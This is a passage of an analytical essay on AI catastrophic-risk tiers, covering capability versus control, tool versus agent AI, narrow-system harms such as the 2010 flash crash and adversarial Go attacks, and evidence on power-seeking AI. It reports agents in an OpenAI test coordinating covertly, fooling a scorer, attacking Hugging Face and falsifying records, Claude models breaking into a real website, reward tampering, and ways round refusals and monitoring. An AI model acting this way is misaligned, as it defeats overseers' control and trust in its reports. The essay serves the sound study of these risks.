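where the sum runs over all the outcomes. Here is an invented example. A lower-tier system has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people, so its expected harm is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 deaths a year. A higher-tier system has a 0.01% chance each year of killing all 8 billion people alive, so its expected harm is 0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000 deaths a year. The second system is a hundred times less likely to cause its disaster, yet its expected harm is 80,000 times greater.

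A ladder can therefore rank disasters correctly by severity even when the more severe ones are less likely. In the example, the smaller disaster would have roughly a 40% chance of happening over 50 years, and the larger one a 0.5% chance. Anyone judging by past incidents would most likely conclude that only the lower tier was a problem.

The comparison also depends on the yearly chance of extinction, which nobody can measure. The two systems would be equally dangerous if that chance were about one in 800 million. Someone who considers the scenario merely far-fetched still has to rank the higher tier as far worse, while someone who considers it impossible can ignore it. No test of an AI system can distinguish one chance in a million from one in a billion, so people with the same evidence can end up with opposite rankings.

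Outcomes of moderate severity can also change the order. If the lower-tier system also had an 8% yearly chance of helping someone start a pandemic that killed ten million people, that would add 800,000 expected deaths and make the two systems' totals equal. Eight per cent is very high, but even 1% would add 100,000.

The number of deaths is a poor measure of harm at the top of the ladder. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the future. People could be disempowered and still live long, comfortable lives, so counting deaths would put the harm at zero.

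### Capability and control

The tiers also combine capability and control, though each can vary without the other. Going from a narrow system, which usually does what its owner wants, to a superintelligence that nobody controls changes both at once, so comparing the two systems doesn't show how much of the added danger comes from each change. The table separates capability from control.

| | Controlled | Uncontrolled |
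|---|---|---|
| **Narrow system** | Does one job for its owner. The main dangers are misuse and misplaced trust. | Does damage within its field before anyone can stop it, as when trading software runs up losses. |
| **AGI** | Does most mental work for whoever commands it. The dangers include mass unemployment, concentrated power and war. | Pursues its own course, but people may still be able to outwit or contain it. |
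| **Superintelligence** | Gives its controllers an enormous advantage over everybody else. | Determines the outcome itself, and people cannot correct it. |

Danger also appears to rise down the controlled column, which partly supports the ladder. Aguirre argues that a controlled AGI would threaten every rival of the company or state that had it. He sees only four ways a race to build one could end: agreement or outside force stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the competitors destroy each other's ability to continue, or several of them go on to superintelligence at about the same time. A government that expected to lose would have a motive to sabotage its rival's data centres first, which could start a war even if the AI did exactly what its owners told it.

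Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, separates intelligence from power in a different way. He represents an agent's real-world impact schematically as

*IKC* + *KC* + *C*

where *I* is its intelligence, *K* its relevant knowledge and *C* its own control over the world, meaning the actions that its tools, permissions and access allow. Each runs from 0 to 1. Because *C* appears in every term, a superintelligence that knows everything relevant but has no way to act or communicate scores zero. A witless program in charge of a missile battery (*I* = 0, *K* = 0, *C* = 1) scores 1. In the table, by contrast, "control" refers to people's control over the machine. The two are connected, since people can keep control of a system by restricting what it is able to do.

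Luuk also simulated the effect of such restrictions. Agents searched for useful discoveries among a hundred possibilities and many more dead ends. On digital problems, which are quick to test, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten of the possibilities needed outside authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times as fast, because intelligence doesn't shorten the wait for an approval. This is encouraging only if the agent cannot get round the approvals, and people disagree about whether a superintelligence could.

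"Uncontrolled" is therefore a separate assumption in the top tier, since it does not follow from capability. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by performance, so a machine that outdid whole research institutes but stopped whenever its operators told it to would meet their definition. Outperforming people at virtually all tasks probably includes outperforming them at escape and sabotage, but a system that can escape control also needs a reason to do so. Most prison guards, for example, could let a prisoner out but don't. The reason usually proposed is that almost any goal gives a system an incentive to keep itself running and gain resources.

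Aguirre gives another argument for the premise, which doesn't depend on the machine resisting. He appeals to Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems. It holds, roughly, that a controller needs as many ways to respond as the thing it controls has ways to vary. He says a person in charge of a superintelligence would be like a fern in charge of General Motors, even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted. If his argument is right, the controlled cell in the bottom row is empty, though he keeps some hope that a very different kind of AI could have mathematically provable safety properties.

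He is less pessimistic about the middle row. He allows that autonomous AI at the level of a human expert might be manageable, because society already more or less manages many clever people with plans of their own. In his view, control becomes harder as the gap in capability between AI and humans widens. That is a reason to expect the two columns to be connected but distinct.

Sienicki and Sienicki write the relationship as a gap that changes over time:

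*G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*)

Here *C*_AI is the AI capabilities that matter, and *C*_control is the ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to check, restrain and interrupt AI systems. If control grows faster than capability, a more capable system can be safer than the one before it. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that nobody has a common scale for the two quantities, and warn that a single score could hide a weakness in one vital safeguard when the others improve. The formula is useful mainly as a reminder that danger doesn't depend on capability alone.

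### Losing control lower down

If capability and control are separate, control might fail well before the top tier. The German writer Karl von Wendt argues that an AI can be uncontrollable before it is generally intelligent. He calls a system uncontrollable if it can evade or counter nearly every measure people take to correct it or limit its influence, and he treats the conflict as a game between the machine and the people trying to stop it. AI has already won several games that experts thought machines would not win for years. To win this one, a system would need to plan, influence people, and recognise that it is part of its own plan and that the plan fails if someone turns it off. It might have little use for many other human abilities, such as moving around a room.

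Overcoming people who want to stop an AI would be harder than winning a board game. The rules of Go are fixed, and a program can practise millions of times, whereas people can call for help, change the rules or cut the power. A system that could handle this would have to know a good deal about persuasion, computer security and institutions, so it would already be fairly general. But it would not have to match a typical person at most cognitive tasks. Von Wendt's argument therefore counts against any ladder that treats AGI as a stage AI must pass through before people can lose control of it.

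*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) distinguishes two levels of power an AI might gain. Bostrom had concentrated on a *decisive strategic advantage*, which is enough to achieve complete world domination. Sotala adds a *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society, defined as serious damage to human well-being around the world with at least ten million deaths. An AI might gain a major strategic advantage through a few "crucial capabilities", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or the manipulation of people. How capable it would have to be depends on the defences it faces. A person authorised to launch a nuclear power's missiles could kill far more than ten million people with ordinary human intelligence.

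Sotala also explains why a fairly weak system might act against people early. A superintelligence with no competitors could wait until it was sure to win. But if several AIs exist, each risks another moving first. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of success today and a 2% chance next year. It would do better to try today. Most such attempts would fail, but some of the failures could still kill millions.

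An AI can also become powerful without breaking out. Its owners might release it for profit, out of conviction or in desperation. It could also gain power while officially confined to giving advice. Sotala suggests that if an AI's advice to a company had never been wrong, nobody would want to risk their job by going against it, and the AI would be in charge in practice.

Chin and colleagues place the threshold even lower. They define control by whether people can achieve their goals, so disruption alone can cause people to lose control, even if no machine gains it. To stay in control, people must keep finding out what is happening, deciding what to do and acting on it. Suppose a health ministry relies on an AI forecast of hospital admissions. If the forecast becomes badly inaccurate and nobody notices, the ministry will send staff to the wrong places, even though the model has no goals and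 has not escaped. Cases like this show that control can fail far below superintelligence, but they are much weaker evidence about permanent loss, because the ministry can recover by counting its patients.

The tiers can be ranked only by their worst cases. An uncontrolled superintelligence could cause any disaster that a lesser system could, and people would have fewer ways to stop it or recover afterwards, so its worst outcome is at least as bad. Nobody can infer from this ranking which disaster is most likely or which will come first. A smaller catastrophe could also help cause a larger one. Sotala expects a disaster that kills around ten million people to weaken institutions and make long-term planning harder, so the next AI to get out of control might do more damage.

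### Can developers avoid the combination?

If the combination is what makes AI most dangerous, developers could leave out one of its parts. Aguirre calls the result Tool AI, which could include a brilliant system that only answers questions, a narrow system that outdoes every expert in its field, or a general assistant no more capable than a person. He argues that physics doesn't need an artificial nuclear physicist because it already has human ones who could use better tools well. He admits that cures for some diseases would take longer to arrive. He doesn't claim that tools are safe, but he distinguishes a chainsaw, which can hurt its user, from a pet tiger, which is dangerous by nature. For tools that act on their own, he wants a guarantee that includes a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it.

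Aguirre would also combine limited components into larger systems that people can follow. He takes this idea partly from the engineer Eric Drexler, who calls his version Comprehensive AI Services. Drexler expects separate services to eventually match or surpass people at every task people can do. They could even help improve AI, usually with people involved. Buyers would have little reason to want a single autonomous system, because a collection of services could do the same work just as well.

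Developers now train one broad model and adapt it to many applications, as Sienicki and Sienicki describe. A translation service and a coding service can run on the same general model, and someone else can connect that model to tools and let it act alone. The most useful narrow systems may also remain general despite being specialised. Aguirre observes that even driving, nominally a narrow task, takes extensive knowledge of the world to do reliably enough.

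Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, sets out a similar plan for Microsoft, where he is in charge of AI. He wants systems that are superhuman in particular domains and have real limits on their autonomy. His main example is medical diagnosis. Microsoft's MAI-DxO solved 85% of the difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* sets its readers, whereas by his account human doctors reach about 20% at best. He expects such systems to pose "less severe" alignment and containment problems, a plausible but modest claim. He also wants everyone to have an AI companion that helps them learn, act and get things done, which fits the plan badly because it is hard to see how such a companion could be narrow.

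The properties are difficult to separate, even deliberately. Aguirre concedes that pushing hard on any one of them tends to increase the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. For example, in an early proposal for tool AI in 2011, Holden Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, calculating which action best served some purpose and then displaying the answer for a person to consider. An agent would make the same calculation and then carry out the action. Because only the last step differs, a tool is easy to build but also easy to convert into an agent.

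Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will give people a motive to remove humans from decisions. One reason is speed. If human review takes up a fraction *h* of the time needed for a decision, even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the whole process by at most a factor of 1/*h*. A trading firm whose staff account for half the delay can at most double its speed by using faster machines, so a competitor without staff in the loop can beat it to trades. As the machine improves, human review accounts for a larger share of the delay, and the incentive to remove it grows.

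People may also stop adding anything useful to an AI's work. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, the person at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later the person mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, human mistakes decided more and more games, some as trivial as a misplaced click. People now mainly help prepare the openings.

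Gwern's second argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think. It can also do anything a tool can by limiting itself to giving answers. This argument is less convincing than the one about speed, because current models got much of their ability from predicting text that people had already written, which requires no action in the world. A company could train a model this way and sell it as a tool, but its customers would rather have the work done than read advice about it. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, part of the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also makes this point about customers and adds that training AI to be effective tends by itself to make it behave more like an agent.

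A tool that leaves decisions to people offers little protection if they follow its advice without thinking. Karnofsky's example of such a tool is a version of Google Maps that leaves the choice of route to the driver. But drivers may not be making that choice, since, as Gwern points out, people follow satellite navigation without checking the directions and can jam a whole neighbourhood as a result.

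Economic pressure does not always prevail, however. Gwern doubts that human pilots still make airliners safer, yet airlines still employ them. He accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can delay the change to agents, although he expects the pressure to continue. Paying for pilots doesn't put an airline at a disadvantage if its competitors have to pay for them too, but developers of tool AI can't be sure that their competitors will accept the same limits. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft will prioritise human control over maximum capability, and that Suleyman recognises that less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely. He thinks that only coordination among companies and governments can solve this.

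Aguirre would use liability law to change companies' incentives. A company that built a system with high autonomy, generality and intelligence would have to pay for any harm the system caused, even if the company had not been careless, and in some cases its executives could face criminal charges. If the system clearly lacked one of those three properties, the company would be liable only if it was at fault. That could make a good tool more profitable than a slightly better agent, at least in countries that adopted the rule.

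## What harm can narrow superhuman systems do?

A narrow system can do harm only through the one thing it does. How much harm it can do depends on how dangerous that activity is, how much people rely on the system and who is using it. A chess program can do very little harm, while systems that trade shares, drive cars, pick targets or design molecules can do much more.

### The flash crash of 2010

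On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell by 9%. More than a trillion dollars of market value disappeared within 30 minutes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock Market Off a Cliff?* Most of it came back almost as quickly. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points but closed only 348 down.

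A computerised sale set off the crash. An investment manager wanted to protect part of its portfolio against falling prices, so it sold 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth over $4 billion. These are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The trader used an algorithm instead of selling the contracts as one block or managing the sale personally. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 50,000 contracts were traded in one minute, it would sell 4,500 in the next, and if panic pushed the volume up to 200,000, it would sell 18,000. It therefore sold fastest when trading was heaviest, and the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

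The algorithm was only one cause of the crash. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner of one of the two regulators that investigated, found no single culprit. Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. When the price of the futures fell, arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, carried the disruption to other markets within minutes. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the records of individual E-mini trades and found that high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. So the market could collapse without any program malfunctioning.

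CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the sale took place, defended the seller by pointing out that the contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume during the sale. These figures are a fair reason to doubt that the size of the sale explains everything, but they are a weaker defence of the algorithm's design, since a human trader would probably have slowed down when prices plunged.

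An automatic pause in trading limited the damage. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the summary of the regulators' report, which describes how the exchange's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause, and prices soon began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled the trades made at the most absurd prices. Few other fields have a single way to halt all activity, or a way to undo the harm the next day.

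None of these programs was intelligent, and they outdid people mainly in speed. The crash also shows that a narrow system's effects can spread beyond its own domain. The selling algorithm traded one product on one exchange, but other traders linked that exchange to the rest of the market.

### Go programs that lose to bad players

Superhuman systems can also fail at the task they do best. KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. Early in its training, it beat ELF OpenGo, a program that won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

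Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat the Go program KataGo. Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves, but this attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could find out how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it had no access to the network's inner workings. During games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and its training used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Longer searches helped KataGo only somewhat, and the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo took ten million search steps before each move.

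The attacker beats KataGo, a program that beats the world's best professionals, by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounds and captures. The attacker otherwise plays so badly that most amateurs can beat it. Wang and colleagues also found that the attack worked on other leading Go programs without further training, and that human experts could learn it and use it to win unaided.

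David Wu, who created KataGo, offers a partial explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview from March 2026. A group of stones survives if it has enough "eyes", empty points that the opponent can't fill. A rule of thumb usually distinguishes real eyes from false ones, but it fails when a group loops back on itself. These loops are rare in the games KataGo plays against itself, so the network evaluates them as if they were ordinary groups. People make the same mistake at first, but they usually understand the exception once someone explains it.

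In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways to remove the weakness, training an attacker against each improved program. The win rates below are for programs that searched 65,536 steps before each move. About 64 steps are enough to make an ordinary KataGo superhuman.

| Defence | How it works | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with rings | KataGo starts some of its training games from positions that contain a ring | 56% |
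| Repeated attack and defence | In each of nine rounds, KataGo trains against the latest attacker, and the attacker then trains against the new KataGo | 42% |
| A different type of network | A transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, replaces a network that builds up from local patterns | 78% |

The defences did work against attacks that the programs had already encountered. After training on rings, KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further, using 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence, its win rate rose from zero to 92%. Another attacker learned a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the attacker then brings one of its own dead groups back to life. It won 91% of its games, though it did worse when KataGo searched deeply.

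Nine rounds of attack and defence made KataGo harder to beat. One newly trained attacker won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 steps, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The final attacker from the nine rounds still won often against very deep search. To a person, this attacker's rings look much like the earlier ones and are no harder to defend against, but what KataGo had learned about the earlier rings did not help it against the new ones.

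Programs have improved since then. In 2025 Ju and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two types of network and cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 games from the original attack, and defences handle old attacks best. Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because he and others have added many examples to its training. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because there are too many variations to cover with examples. KataGo switched to stronger transformer networks in the summer of 2026, after the interview. This may not have fixed the problem, because the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built had the same weakness.

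Losing at Go harms nobody, but the experiments show that a system can be highly skilled on average without being reliable, even in a game with fixed rules and few legal moves, where one would expect reliability to be easy. A bank's fraud filter or an army's missile-warning system also faces opponents who can look for its weaknesses. Its performance on ordinary cases would be little evidence of how it copes with someone who has spent months practising on a copy. Keeping the system secret helps less than one might hope, because the Go attack also beat programs that the attacker had never trained against.

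### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have no opponent trying to trick them, and on average their record is very good. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo did the analysis itself, but a gap that large would be hard to dismiss. The analysis is less informative about deaths, which are much rarer than injuries and therefore take many more miles to compare.

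On 11 November 2026, California nonetheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to the same Fortune article, several had driven into a closed construction zone, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

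The crash figures and the suspension are compatible because an average over 270 million miles mostly reflects ordinary driving. A car can do extremely well on that average and still handle a closed freeway worse than a learner driver would. For a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a human driver, the average is the better guide. A regulator also has to worry about the rare situation in which many cars make the same mistake, since a whole fleet may run the same software.

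Several things limit the harm. A crash usually involves only a few people, the state can ban the cars from one type of road without banning them everywhere, and the company can halt its freeway service all at once. A week after the suspension, Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. But the option of stopping the cars depends on people having another way to travel. It would be much less attractive in a city that had given up its buses and taxis, and regulators there might accept a flaw that they would not tolerate today.

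### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

Choosing military targets is dangerous even if the software that helps do it works perfectly. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab.

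AI's role in their deaths is disputed. Newsweek describes press reports, based on accounts from US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

These accounts may not contradict each other. A program that correctly processes an outdated record will still produce a wrong target, and a human analyst with the same record might have made the same mistake. AI would then have contributed mainly because it was fast and people trusted it, which left them less time and less inclination to check whether the record was up to date. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, and at that rate a single flaw in the data could quickly turn into many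 strikes. The figure doesn't measure how long anyone looked at each target, since many officers can work in parallel and may have prepared some of the list before the war.

A system with a narrow use can still run on a general model. Maven, for example, reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's head, said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike. A human decision is a safeguard only if the person has the evidence and time to reject the target, the condition Sienicki and Sienicki set for any reviewer. If the model's supplier cannot tell whether it played a part, outsiders will find it hard to judge whether that condition was met.

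There were far fewer safeguards to keep the error from causing harm than in the flash crash. An exchange can pause trading and cancel a sale, but a missile strike can't be undone. Safeguards such as current intelligence, lists of protected sites and officers who are free to refuse have to work before the strike.

### Biological and chemical design tools

Biological and chemical design tools are the main reason to think that a narrow system could contribute to mass casualties. Tools that help scientists design medicines or predict how proteins behave could also help someone design a weapon. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how researchers in 2022 redirected a drug-discovery system towards harmful molecules, and it produced tens of thousands of candidates within hours. The researchers only changed what they asked the system to find; it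 was no more capable than before and remained under their control.

To turn a list of candidates into a weapon, someone would still have to make a substance, test it and use it without getting caught, and most of the candidates might not work as predicted. The tool does none of this, so its danger depends heavily on its user. A design tool is most useful to people already trained to act on its results, and few of them want to kill anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the skill and access to create new pathogens. They expect AI assistants to increase that number greatly, but such assistants are general systems. A narrow design tool would be more likely to help existing experts cause more harm.

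This protection is weakest for pathogens, because one capable and malicious group might be enough. Unlike a chemical weapon, a pathogen can keep spreading from person to person long after the attacker has stopped. The narrowness of the tool and the size of the original attack would then not limit the number of victims. To show how fast a pathogen can spread, Hendrycks and colleagues cite the omicron variant of Covid-19, which infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection.

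Hendrycks and colleagues propose better biosecurity and restricted access to the most dangerous models. Turchin and Denkenberger include threats to civilisation even in their lowest class of AI. Their reasoning supports focusing on people, because narrow systems depend on them and methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not apply. An operator can keep a tool on its own servers and check who uses it. Once anyone can download the tool, the operator can no longer control access, and the remaining safeguards are controls on materials and laboratories, and public health measures.

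A design tool of this kind would be in Tier 1 of the Future of Life Institute's ladder, alongside AlphaFold, if its only strength was expert performance in its field. It would then need only a safety audit before release. An audit may be enough for most systems in the tier, but it would be far too little for a tool that could make a pandemic worse, and a regulator could not identify such a tool by its narrowness or lack of autonomy.

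## What does general AI without safeguards add, and what do today's agents show?

A narrow design tool leaves most of the work to its user, and few people can do that work. A general system can take over much of it. It can explain a result, plan the next steps, write the software and, if it has the necessary access, carry out the plan. Harmful projects then require less human skill. A system that chooses its own steps can also do harm that nobody asked for.

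### Misuse and misbehaviour

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the company's preparations for releasing a powerful new model, treats misuse and misbehaviour as separate dangers. Misuse is when someone with bad aims uses a model that does what it is told, while misbehaviour is when the model takes unauthorised actions that no user wants. Only misbehaviour can amount to active loss of control, because a misused system is still under someone's control.

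Astra makes both dangers more serious. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in the model. OpenAI applies this label to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

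By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the standard. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. These results show what Astra can do when asked, so they are not evidence that it would attack anyone on its own.

### Safeguards and what fails without them

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and stay within their instructions. When OpenAI tried to trick its models into giving prohibited help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried eight times would have about even odds of succeeding at least once. The UK government described similar progress in December 2025. Its testers needed minutes to find a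 general way around one model's rules and several hours for a later model's, but they could still bypass every system they tested.

Safety training offers little protection once anyone can download a model. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, calls removing an open model's guardrails "trivial" in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). The alternative is to restrict access. Epoch AI thinks such limits are probably why the most capable models have so far mostly helped defenders find and fix more software flaws. It would expect many more attacks as sophisticated as the Hugging Face break-in if those models became widely available.

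Monitoring can catch problems that training misses. A second program, often another AI model, reads an agent's actions and written reasoning, and can raise an alarm or stop the agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. OpenAI has since extended the coverage, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A fast agent could do a lot in that hour, though the version of the monitoring for customers can stop suspicious activity automatically.

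Security measures limit what a system can reach, whatever it is trying to do. They failed in three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the failures to a configuration error in another company's test environment, which gave Claude models internet access even though their instructions described a simulation without it. In one case, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. Claude could not find the fictional target, so it broke into the real website.

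Law can oblige developers to maintain all these safeguards. The European Union's Code of Practice, for example, makes loss of control one of four systemic risks that developers must assess and reduce. Where no such duty exists, a company sets its own limits and can change them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its main safety document as its models approached or reached the thresholds in it. The rewrite could make the rules stricter, and OpenAI did voluntarily pause some training for two weeks and hold back its largest planned run until 28 August. American legislators called for new measures after the summer's incidents, and Rep. Lieu's office has publicised one proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act.

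### The evidence up to mid-2025

Until the summer of 2026, the evidence that agents might misbehave came mostly from experiments. Uuk and colleagues identified eight properties that, according to theoretical accounts, a power-seeking AI would need to escape control. They then graded the quality of the evidence in 19 studies of those properties, found in searches up to August 2025. The newest models in the studies date from mid-2025.

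They judged each study on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it is meant to. For example, a model that lies in an experiment may be deceiving people strategically or just playing the part the prompt suggests. Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property, and external validity is whether the result would hold outside the laboratory.

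Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 assessments. Three of the authors independently rated each kind of validity as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient, and the majority rating was used. A single "insufficient" rating made the study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, two or more "reasonable" ratings made the property "highly" plausible or implausible, depending on what the study had found, and a majority of "doubtful" ratings made it "weakly" plausible or implausible.

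A property got a "highly" verdict overall only if at least one study was that strong and no usable evidence pointed the other way. It got a "weakly" verdict if the evidence mostly pointed one way, and "speculative" if the evidence was evenly divided or all speculative. Uuk and colleagues also estimated what stricter and more lenient raters would have concluded.

| Property | Meaning | Assessments for / against | Verdict | Strict to lenient raters |
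|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Pursues goals and carries out plans by itself | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Copies itself and keeps the copies running | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learns a goal that works in training but is wrong elsewhere | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
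| Persuasion | Changes people's minds | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploits flaws in how its work is scored | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resists being shut down | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knows what it is and what situation it is in | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
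| Strategic deception | Creates false beliefs in order to achieve something | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

The evidence for deception is the broadest, but in most of the experiments researchers told the model to deceive or strongly nudged it to do so. The evidence on reward hacking is thinner, but more worrying in one respect, because some models cheated in a way nobody had trained them to. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at, and some models then rewrote their own reward. They did so in fewer than 1% of cases, but further training did not eliminate the behaviour.

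Pan and colleagues (2025) found that AI systems could copy themselves, but Black and colleagues (2025) found that models still fell short on the skills needed for replication. Neither group showed a model surviving on its own against realistic obstacles. Phuong and colleagues (2025) found that the models they studied failed tests of situational awareness.

Uuk and colleagues rate loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. They are rating the strength of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. A danger could be very likely and still have only weak studies behind it because nobody has found a good way to test for it. The overall rating is also looser than the ratings of individual properties. They didn't calculate it from those ratings, and it reflects that no property did better than "weakly plausible". If an AI needed all eight properties to escape control, the doubts about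 replication and situational awareness should lower the overall rating. But an AI might do serious damage without copying itself, so the list may be too demanding.

The ratings are fairly subjective. The three raters agreed unanimously on 60% of the scores, but they chose "doubtful" 79% of the time, so they would often have agreed by chance. Their agreement was 0.24 on Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.67 on another measure, designed for lopsided ratings like these. The raters also saw assessments by AI models, so their judgements were not completely independent.

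The three authors who did the rating, out of six in total, all list the Future of Life Institute as an affiliation. The institute opposes AGI, which might lead its staff to exaggerate the danger. The authors also picked studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results. The verdicts are modest despite this, so I worry more that they are out of date than that they are exaggerated.

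None of the studies received a "reasonable" rating for external validity. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible researchers may never reach that rating for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test of whether an agent would attack outsiders requires giving it the chance to do so. In July 2026, several agents had a real opportunity to attack outsiders.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

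On 8 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. Two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days.

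Many of these agents had impossible tasks because of mistakes in the test. They worked together to fool the automatic scorer, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. METR concludes that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They were also worried about a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never put in place, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

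The agents also organised themselves. One became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to help the others. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained false records of what an agent had done, though all the falsifications were small.

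Uuk and colleagues did not know whether reward hacking would appear without conditions designed to produce it, or whether models would deceive without a prompt that invited deception. The agents did both on a large scale, which goes a long way towards filling those gaps. They also cooperated, which isn't among the eight properties. An assessment of one model at a time could easily miss a danger that depends on hundreds of agents sharing what they learn.

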